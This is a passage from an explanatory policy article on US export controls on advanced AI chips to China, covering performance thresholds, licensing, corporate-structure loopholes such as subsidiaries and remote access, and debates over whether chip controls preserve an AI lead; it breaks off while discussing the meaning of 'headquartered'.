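# Chip controls on strategic rivals' AI, and how corporate structure undermines them

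## Chips, export rules and corporate groups

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and other countries it regards as strategic rivals. These chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The controls took their present form in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule's stated purpose is to keep that compute from advancing China's military modernization and surveillance.

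The controls target countries, but the buyers are companies, and a company in Beijing can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, buy half of a firm in Malaysia, purchase through a shell company, or rent time on chips that someone else owns. Companies from restricted countries have obtained compute by all of these routes, and since 2023 US officials have spent much of their effort trying to close them.

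### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers arranged in tables. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and adjust the numbers. To run it, they multiply a user's input through the tables to produce an answer. Both jobs consist almost entirely of one small step, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. An ordinary processor does a modest number of these steps at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. The best-known AI chips come from the US company Nvidia, whose H100, from 2022, has become the usual basis for comparison.

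Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so their owners install them side by side in data centers, which have the electricity, cooling and fast cabling they need. An engineer in one country can send data and instructions over a network to a data center in another and get a finished model back. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this remote access as use of the chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity, while the hardware stays with its owner. Export law developed around things that cross borders, but renting lets someone abroad use the chips without moving them across a border.

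To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation is the multiply-and-add step just described. The 2 is there because industry data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input, so each operation on more precise numbers counts for more. The H100 can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If the results differ by bit length, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest. It ignores the faster speeds that makers quote for tables with many zeros, which a chip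 can skip.

The 2023 rule set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. It also caught chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if they had a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density cutoff is 5.92, so a chip that just reaches a TPP of 1,600 is controlled if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Without a density test, a maker could sell small, dense chips below the main limit, and customers could connect more of them. Chips over the limits fall in export category 3A090, and computers containing them in 4A090. "Advanced AI chips" here means both, though the rules use the term "advanced computing items".

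TPP is a rough guide to how useful a chip is to a developer. It measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a chip can run a large model. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has more and faster memory, yet the National Law Review (2026) lists both at 15,832. But anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet and add up the figures for a group of chips to get their aggregate TPP. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, a cabinet of 72 newer B200 chips at 36,000 each, has an aggregate TPP of 2,592,000. Analysts often express mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. By TPP, that rack equals about 164 H100s.

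### How a license requirement works

Most goods leave the United States without an export license. BIS keeps a list of items that may need one, and whether a shipment does depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An item that needs a license may not be exported without BIS's permission.

For advanced AI chips, the destination alone triggered the license requirement for about 40 countries until November 2026, and for about 45 since then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The most tightly controlled of these form Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has 22 members by the National Law Review's count, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong has the same license requirements as mainland China. Macau's are not automatically the same, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for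 Advanced Computing Rule* treat it as a separate destination. The chip rules therefore use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" when they mean the whole restricted group.

A company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, needs a license to receive the chips even in a country such as Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this headquarters test to November 17, 2023.

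Some requirements also depend on what the seller knows about how the chips will be used. Knowledge here includes being aware that a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid liability by ignoring an obvious risk.

US export rules also cover what happens to an item after it leaves the United States. A re-export from one foreign country to another can need a license, and so can a transfer between users within one foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines to its own Korean subsidiary for assembly in 2021 and 2022. From there, the machines went to a Chinese customer without the required license. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows.

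An exporter who applies for a license must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total TPP of the goods. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order, under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. Officials then judge the application under a standing policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for chips going to D:5 countries and Macau. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China into case-by-case review, including those of the H200. Applicants for these sales must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The government can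 therefore change a license requirement from a near-total ban to a supervised trade, or back, without changing which chips or buyers it covers.

These controls would have little effect if they covered only goods made in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. The US government claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, the rule covers an item made wholly abroad if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it is made with equipment that embodies US designs. Chip factories everywhere depend on such software and equipment, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip. The rule has several versions for different products and recipients, so license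 requirements for foreign-made items vary. The version for advanced AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and the November 2026 changes preserved that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Between 2020 and 2024, the German firm Bosch shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the goods as subject to US export rules under the foreign direct product rule, and in June 2026 Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million.

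Huawei figured in that case because it was on the Entity List, a different kind of instrument. The list names foreign parties in any country and requires a license to send them specified US items. Applications usually face a presumption of denial. The list thus lets the government restrict a firm without restricting the firm's whole country. Until September 2025, it covered only the parties it named, so it left out even companies with close corporate and financial ties to a listed firm.

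### Companies that own companies

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, controls, normally by holding more than half of the shares. Parents often have parents themselves, and the ultimate parent is the company at the top. An affiliate is, loosely, any company linked to another by ownership, even if the other owns only part of it. A joint venture is a company that two or more firms set up together, dividing its shares between them, and it may have no single parent.

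A shell company has a registration, directors and perhaps a bank account, but little or no business of its own. Shells have lawful uses, such as holding a patent or a building, but they are also a cheap way to hide who is buying. In a spin-off, a parent turns one of its units into an independent company and gives or sells the shares to others. The National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule was meant to make data centers check who owns or controls their customers, so that companies could not escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

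Who owns a company, who controls it and where it is located are separate facts. A shareholder with 40 percent of a company may control it through the right to appoint most of the board. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, have their headquarters in China, but their top holding companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A rule therefore has to specify which of these facts counts, and a group can change some of them with a few filings.

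The law treats each company as a person separate from its owners, a principle much older than export controls. A company holds its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. The classic statement of the principle is the 1897 English decision *Salomon v Salomon*. A bootmaker had turned his business into a company and owned all but six of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords ruled that he was not liable for its debts. US courts apply the same principle and set it aside only in unusual circumstances, such as fraud. Investors rely on it because it lets them put money into a venture without risking everything they own.

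Export lawyers also long relied on the legal separateness of companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), an unlisted subsidiary that was legally distinct "was not tainted" by its parent's presence on the Entity List. This principle undermines controls aimed at a country because a firm there can set up a new company elsewhere. Unless the rule expressly counts the owner, the new company may buy what its parent may not.

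### The rules since 2022

The US rules took their present form in eight steps, two of which loosened or suspended earlier ones.

| Date | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to China | In force, as amended |
| October 2023 | BIS defines the limits by TPP, adds countries and introduces the headquarters test | Still the basis of the controls |
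| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires a license for advanced AI chips worldwide | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will rescind it | Completed by the November 2026 rescission |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends listings to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
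| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Extended by two months in November 2026 |
| May 2026 | BIS guidance confirms that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau need a license | In force |
| November 2026 | The Remote Access Rule covers data centers abroad that supply much compute to companies from restricted countries | In force since November 19, 2026; open to public comment |

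The reversals had different causes. Morrison Foerster says the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned because of a change of administration and protests from industry and allied governments. The United States paused the Affiliates Rule in a bargain with China, which suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not withdrawn or substantively revised the Affiliates Rule, which will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts.

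US officials now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they mean AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the Remote Access Rule, that the change follows Executive Order 14434. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in that text is an ordinary advanced AI chip.

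## Deciding whether chips are the right lever

The rules since 2022 all rest on one argument. More compute lets a developer train stronger models and run them for more people. China cannot yet make enough advanced AI chips for its own developers, and a few firms outside China supply nearly all the rest. If the United States keeps those firms from selling the chips to Chinese buyers, Chinese AI should advance more slowly and reach fewer users. The argument depends on every one of these claims, and some are much better supported than others.

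### From compute to a lead

The link between compute and capability has the most evidence behind it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more to buy more chips.

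They spent it because they could predict the return. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", which relate a model's error at guessing the next word of a text to the model's size, training data and training compute. The error falls smoothly along a power law as all three increase. Each further cut of the same proportion multiplies the compute required, so a developer with twice its rival's compute gets only a modest edge. Scaling laws predict particular skills less well, some of which appear suddenly.

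Training is only part of the demand for chips. Leading labs probably now use most of their development compute for internal research, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that favors tight chip controls. Developers also need chips to run their finished models for users. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates by Nvidia and by Amazon's cloud business that running models accounts for 80 to 90 percent of AI workloads. A company short of chips has to use them sparingly for training, research, and running models.

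IFP estimated that factories in the United States and partner countries had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality. It expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 26.1 million from US designers. The forecasts IFP collected for Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of more than two, but even the highest is a small fraction of the US total.

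The chip supply outside China depends on very few firms. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia's share of the market for data center AI chips was above 90 percent.

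ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an IFP estimate that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP expects this to produce a lead of about 13 months. The research group Epoch AI finds an actual lead of about seven months, and most of the argument over chip controls is about the six-month difference between these figures.

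### Four properties, and how they fare abroad

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talented researchers, because outsiders can detect and measure compute, its holder can deny others access to it, and few firms supply it. Their argument is about AI governance in general, and a company that buys or rents chips outside its home country is a harder case.

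Large AI data centers are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling, and satellites can photograph the building that houses it. But a photograph doesn't show who owns the company that runs the servers, or whose model is training on them. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it, and that operators would have to monitor and report how customers use their machines. So if a Chinese developer rents capacity in Malaysia, US officials may know all about the chips without knowing who is using them.

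Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time, whereas many people can use the same algorithm at once, and a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. But once a chip is abroad, its holder decides who uses it, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company has no reason to exclude its parent. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) cites one chip industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were shipped during the year when companies could read the rules as allowing sales to such subsidiaries. Nvidia disputes that it took part and says a letter from the Commerce Department had already imposed a license requirement on it.

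Renting is easier to govern than buying in one respect, because an owner who rents out chips can cut off a customer at any time, provided the owner knows who the customer is. A seller cannot stop a subsidiary from using chips it has already received. The May 2026 guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

The third property, quantifiability, holds up well in a foreign purchase, since an order states how many chips of which type the buyer wants. Rentals are harder to count. A customer can split its hours between two data centers under two company names, and then nobody has a record of the total that matters to BIS. Sastry and colleagues suggest that providers check their customers' identities and report large users to the government, which would help only if the checks identified the company behind the name.

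A few firms design and make AI chips, more build them into servers, and still more resell the servers or run data centers. Officials can control each chip once, as it leaves the factory, by watching a handful of companies. To control who uses it afterwards, they have to watch many firms in many countries. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran most of the data centers outside China that could train large models, which would make this task manageable as long as Chinese customers had nowhere else to rent.

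### What the control should achieve

Besides preventing the military and surveillance uses named in the 2023 rule, supporters of the controls want to extend the US lead in AI models and limit the compute Chinese companies have for deploying them. These aims require restricting chips to different degrees, and a control that serves one aim well can do little for another.

Take the lead first. If capability rises by equal steps each time compute multiplies, the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' compute. Scaling from IFP's estimate of 13 months for a ratio of 16 gives

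lead in months ≈ 13 × log(ratio) / log(16)

so each halving of the ratio costs a little over three months. At a ratio of 8 the lead would be about 10 months, and at 4 about six and a half. This is a simplification, since IFP's estimate has its own uncertainties, but the shape matters for policy. A leaky control still preserves some lead. Equally, officials who cut the rival's compute in half yet again gain only another three months.

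Nobody has settled how long a lead would be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down and work on safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls for this reason how long a lead they needed, and none had a clear answer. Without one, there is no way to judge whether the controls deny rivals enough chips.

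Chip controls limit deployment roughly in proportion to the chips denied. With half the chips, a company can serve about half as many users, or run half as many AI agents, at a given quality. Partial denial therefore sets a rival back more in deployment than in the race for the best model. TPP is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for deployment because it leaves out memory. IFP points out that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China with roughly a sixth of the H100's TPP, is better than the H100 at running models.

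Critics of chip controls have their strongest case on military uses, because many of these need little compute. Google DeepMind used fewer than 10²³ operations to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can. About 43 H100 chips could do that in three months, on Sastry and colleagues' assumptions that each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second and that developers achieve 30 percent of that in practice. A laboratory could get that many chips through almost any shell company. Running one copy of a large general model also takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download.

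Supporters reply that some of the worst uses need scale. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls, warns of a world in which the best models "enable automated repression at scale". Monitoring a whole population, or running thousands of hacking agents at once, would take many chips. The reply is a good one for those uses, but it doesn't cover a narrow weapons program with a few dozen chips. A control on bulk sales cannot stop such a program, and officials would have to pursue it as an ordinary smuggling case.

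### A worked example: the B30A

In 2025 Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its flagship chip at the time, the B300. According to press reports, it would have half the B300's performance at about half the price. Its expected TPP of 30,000 was nearly twice the H100's and more than 18 times the limit of 1,600 that applies to dense chips. Halving a chip's performance does little to hold back a buyer who can connect twice as many chips. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster of equal performance, mostly because it would need more networking equipment.

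IFP then compared how much new AI compute the United States and China would each acquire in nine scenarios for 2026. It assumed that US designers would produce 26.1 million H100-equivalents, that Chinese firms would produce about 630,000, and that US buyers would get three quarters of whatever US output did not go to China. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States gets about 19.6 million, 31 times China's own production. In the other scenarios, some US chips reach China. IFP calculated each of these twice, once assuming chipmakers could expand output to meet the extra demand and once assuming every chip for China meant one fewer for everyone else.

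| Policy in 2026 | US-designed chips reaching China | US advantage if output can grow | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of planned US output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Conservative B30A sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Baseline B30A sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
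| All US chipmakers sell | 45% of planned US output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

(For the 1.6 in the last row, IFP's text puts the Chinese purchase at 31 percent of planned output. That is China's share after output has grown; the ratio itself only works out with 45 percent.)

The ratio depends most on the first few percent of leakage, and less on whether output can grow. IFP based its 4 percent figure on an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Because China makes so few chips of its own, smuggling on that scale would more than double its supply and cut the US advantage by nearly two thirds. Legal purchases through foreign subsidiaries would have the same effect. If the industry estimate of hundreds of thousands meant 300,000 chips, all of them B200s, they would add up to about 680,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than IFP expected all Chinese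 chipmakers to produce in 2026.

These ratios are rough. They count only chips acquired in a single year, ignoring the stock each side already had, and they compare whole countries, while the 16-to-1 estimate compares leading labs. The formula above gives a lead of about 16 months for a ratio of 31, 11 or 12 months for 11.7, and six and a half months for 4. By these estimates, a ban with some smuggling would produce a lead perhaps five months longer than conservative sales would.

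The Trump administration approved the H200 for China in December 2025 but never approved a chip from the newer Blackwell line. In January 2026 BIS attached conditions, including a ban on military use and a cap on Chinese purchases at half the volume sold to US customers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. By March Washington was considering a further limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, and Beijing had reportedly agreed to let the chips in, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026).

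Few of the H200s arrived. Beijing later withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in November some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still booked $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In IFP's conservative scenario, more than four million H100-equivalents went to China in 2026, so the legal trade has stayed far below anything in its lower three rows and is closer to the rows with a ban.

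### Better algorithms

Chip controls depend on chips staying necessary, but each year developers do more with fewer of them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware, and the decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to under 5-fold two years later. Even so, a rival that wants to run last year's best model needs far fewer chips this year.

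Training a model to a given capability also takes less compute each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the compute needed falls about sixfold annually. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates a much faster fall of 16 to 60 times a year for developers who follow behind the leaders. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objects that this result is driven by a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a great deal of compute to make up for weak algorithms.

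The disagreement matters because the rate of algorithmic progress determines how long chip controls can hold a rival back. Suppose a rival has one sixteenth of the leader's compute, its compute stays constant, and it learns of every new algorithm. It can match the leader's present model once the compute required has fallen 16-fold. That takes 19 months if the requirement falls 6-fold a year, 12 months if it falls 16-fold, and eight months if it falls 60-fold.

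In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. On the same assumptions as for AlphaFold, 10²⁶ operations would take about 43,000 H100s three months. A single Chinese customer with the 75,000 H200s that Washington considered allowing could finish such a run in under two months.

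backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the conclusion that compute too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous, if it is not already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

The best reply to all this is that a final training run is the visible end of a much larger effort. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

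software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labor and one sixteenth of the compute, a lab would progress at about 29 percent (16^−0.45) of the leader's pace. The 0.45 exponent is one researcher's guess, and a lab can also learn from its competitors' papers.

Some algorithms are also useful only to developers with a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A method that saves 10 percent in a small training run might be four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a real example, the transformer, which is the design behind nearly all current language models and brought gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale. It also describes a counterexample, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which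 trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 1,300 chips for three months.

Sastry and colleagues' distinction between absolute and relative capability is the right way to weigh the objection. Efficiency gains soon put any fixed level of capability within a poorer rival's reach. They also help the richer developer, who can combine them with more chips, so the gap at the frontier can persist even as less advanced capabilities become cheap. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival from reaching a particular capability, but preventing it permanently requires another instrument.

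### Copying models

A rival can also save compute by learning from a stronger model. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that developers can use to train another. Anthropic traced more than 16 million such exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026, Anthropic was counting more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The main target is step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive capability to build, according to Cheung (2026) in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

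DeepSeek used distillation to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. IFP estimates that distillation cuts about six and a half months from the 13-month lead that the US compute advantage should provide, which would explain nearly all of the gap between the expected lead and the observed one. War on the Rocks concludes that traditional export controls cannot preserve a strategic lead because of distillation.

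That goes too far, because copying requires a better model to copy, so it brings a follower closer without putting it in front. Copying also takes compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a copy's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and partly on the compute available to train the new model. A company that has copied a model still needs chips to run it for customers, so distillation does little to weaken controls meant to limit deployment. By IFP's own calculation, the remaining six and a half months come from compute.

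The objection does show that chip controls work much better alongside measures against copying. US developers now hide their models' full reasoning from users and screen for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around this. ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer Chinese customers access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through overseas proxies. It also explains that coding is hard to protect because the actions a model takes on a programmer's own computer stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that delay is harmful because Chinese developers lock in gains from each generation of US models they distill, and some of those gains may help them build the next (CNAS 2026).

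### China's own chips, and lost sales

Denying a country chips gives it a reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues expect controls to strengthen China's economic incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement. They think building one would be incredibly difficult, but that it could eventually remove the leverage the controls depend on. Nvidia and others share this worry and argue for selling China good chips, so that Huawei has fewer customers to learn from and less money to invest.

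IFP responds that having fewer customers would not slow Chinese chipmakers much, because they are limited by a lack of chipmaking equipment, which US and allied controls also cover. It adds that Beijing would create demand for Huawei in any case, for example by keeping US chips out of critical infrastructure. Events since have supported the second point, with 600,000 licensed H200s stuck in Hong Kong because China has not approved them. The delay fits less well with IFP's prediction that Beijing's limits on imports would be short-lived because Chinese companies needed the chips so badly.

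The first answer depends on the equipment controls continuing to work. IFP itself considers them the better long-term tool, but complains that when it wrote, most Chinese buyers could still get some older lithography machines capable of making advanced processors. If Chinese factories do solve their equipment problem, a ban on chip sales will do little to keep advanced chips from China.

Lost sales matter to US policy because chipmakers pay for new designs out of revenue. China provided about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The November 2026 rules on remote access reach further because they affect sales to data centers in third countries. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that these rules could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the rules would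 not affect total revenue because the company had a long backlog of orders for newer chips.

Kress's answer is also the main reply to the objection. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that does not go to China goes to someone else. IFP adds that a weaker chip for China uses the same factory capacity and scarce memory as a stronger one for a US customer, and that Chinese cloud companies with US chips would compete with American ones. None of this would hold if AI spending fell and Nvidia had chips to spare. Every sale the rules blocked would then be lost income, and the pressure to relax them would grow.

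### Relations with China

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want the United States and China to agree on limits to its development, and controls that Beijing regards as hostile may make such an agreement harder to reach. After the November 2026 rules, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures. An agreement would probably rely on counting chips and watching large data centers. Sastry and colleagues warn that two separate supply chains would weaken anyone's ability to govern AI through compute, and China's compliance would be much harder to verify if it made its own chips in its own factories.

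ChinaTalk's reply does not depend on an agreement. It argues that Chinese labs rely so much on following US ones that a US slowdown would slow them too, and that the US compute advantage would shrink only gradually if US labs gave up part of it. On this view, the controls make it safer for the United States to regulate its own companies first. Amodei's case for a large lead is similar. Qian doubts this would work in practice, because how far ahead Americans feel they have to be depends more on perceived threats than on measured gaps. If so, the lead would never seem large enough to give some of it up for safety, and the controls would have lost some goodwill without this benefit.

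The record so far does not show that controls make bargaining impossible. The bargain between the United States and China over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths survived the rules on remote access, since the two governments extended it in the same month that BIS issued them. But that bargain was about trade, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule to get it. Chinese firms have therefore had more than a year to buy controlled goods through affiliates the rule would cover.

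## Choosing whom the control binds

An export rule has to define which buyers need a license, and almost every definition leaves someone out, so an affiliate can buy chips that its listed owner cannot. The definition can use any of six facts about a sale: where the chips are going, whether the buyer's name is on a list, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, who owns it, who controls it in fact, and who will use the compute. US rules use all six, some only in a minor way. Some of these facts cost a company much less to change than others.

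### One group under six tests

Take an invented company in Shanghai that develops AI models and wants to train one on 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. BIS has put it on the Entity List. It could get the compute abroad through any of four companies:

- its wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia;
- a joint venture in Singapore, in which it holds 40 percent of the shares and appoints three of the five directors, while a local property company holds the rest;
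- a spin-off in Singapore, which it sold to a Singapore citizen and which the same managers still run;
- an independent data center in Japan, with Japanese owners, which rents chips to it.

In each case the Shanghai company would use the chips for training. The table shows who would need a license if the rule used only one test and restricted China but not Malaysia, Singapore or Japan. The ownership and control tests start with companies headquartered in a restricted country, so the Shanghai company would need a license under both.

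| Test | Shanghai parent | Malaysian subsidiary | Joint venture | Spin-off | Japanese data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of the chips | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Name on a list | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Ownership of at least 50 percent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Control in fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
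| Use of the compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests lower in the table cover more of the group, but a seller needs to know more to apply them. The delivery address is on the order, and a name takes seconds to check. Finding the ultimate parent means tracing a chain of companies, and finding out who controls the spin-off may mean reading private contracts. To apply the use test, the seller would have to know who will log in to the machines next year.

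All six tests miss chips sold inside the United States, because export controls do not apply to domestic sales. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) confirm that even its worldwide controls exclude shipments into the country. The Shanghai company could therefore open a subsidiary in California and buy its chips there. It could also rent chips there, since the Remote Access Rule does not by its terms cover data centers on US soil, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

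### Addresses and names

A destination test is the easiest kind of control to apply, but buyers can also escape it most easily, just by taking delivery in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips while BIS was tightening its controls on China. The National Law Review attributes this largely to data centers that sold compute to Chinese customers.

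The test applies equally to everyone inside a restricted country, so a European drug company's laboratory in Shanghai needs a license just as a Chinese military institute does. Country Group D:5 was not drawn up with AI in mind, so it includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

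In November 2026 BIS added a license requirement for five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The subsidiary, the joint venture and the spin-off now all need a license, whoever owns them, and so does a Malaysian university with no connection to China. A US-headquartered company in the same town does not need one if its supplier files monthly reports. The outcome of an application still depends on the buyer, because BIS reviews sales to the five countries case by case but mostly presumes denial for buyers headquartered in D:5 or Macau.

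A list of names is easy for sellers to use because they can load it into the software that screens their orders. For this reason, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) asked for more lists in place of general warning signs. Few innocent buyers end up on a list, because officials choose each name. But a newly created company won't be on the list. Without the Affiliates Rule, a listing extends only to the company's branch offices in the same country, according to the law firm analysis in Mondaq's *BIS Expands List-Based Controls* (2025). Registering a company can take days, while officials need evidence and agreement among agencies before they can list it. BIS gave the burden of continually adding affiliates as one of its reasons for turning to ownership.

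### What "headquartered" means

The headquarters test is the main US control on Chinese companies buying chips outside the restricted countries. It depends on two terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent", that have no settled definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them to the chip rules in October 2023 and asked the public in the same document how to define them. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied in January 2024, after BIS had published answers to common questions, that the meaning was still ambiguous. BIS's May 2026 guidance restates the test without defining either term.

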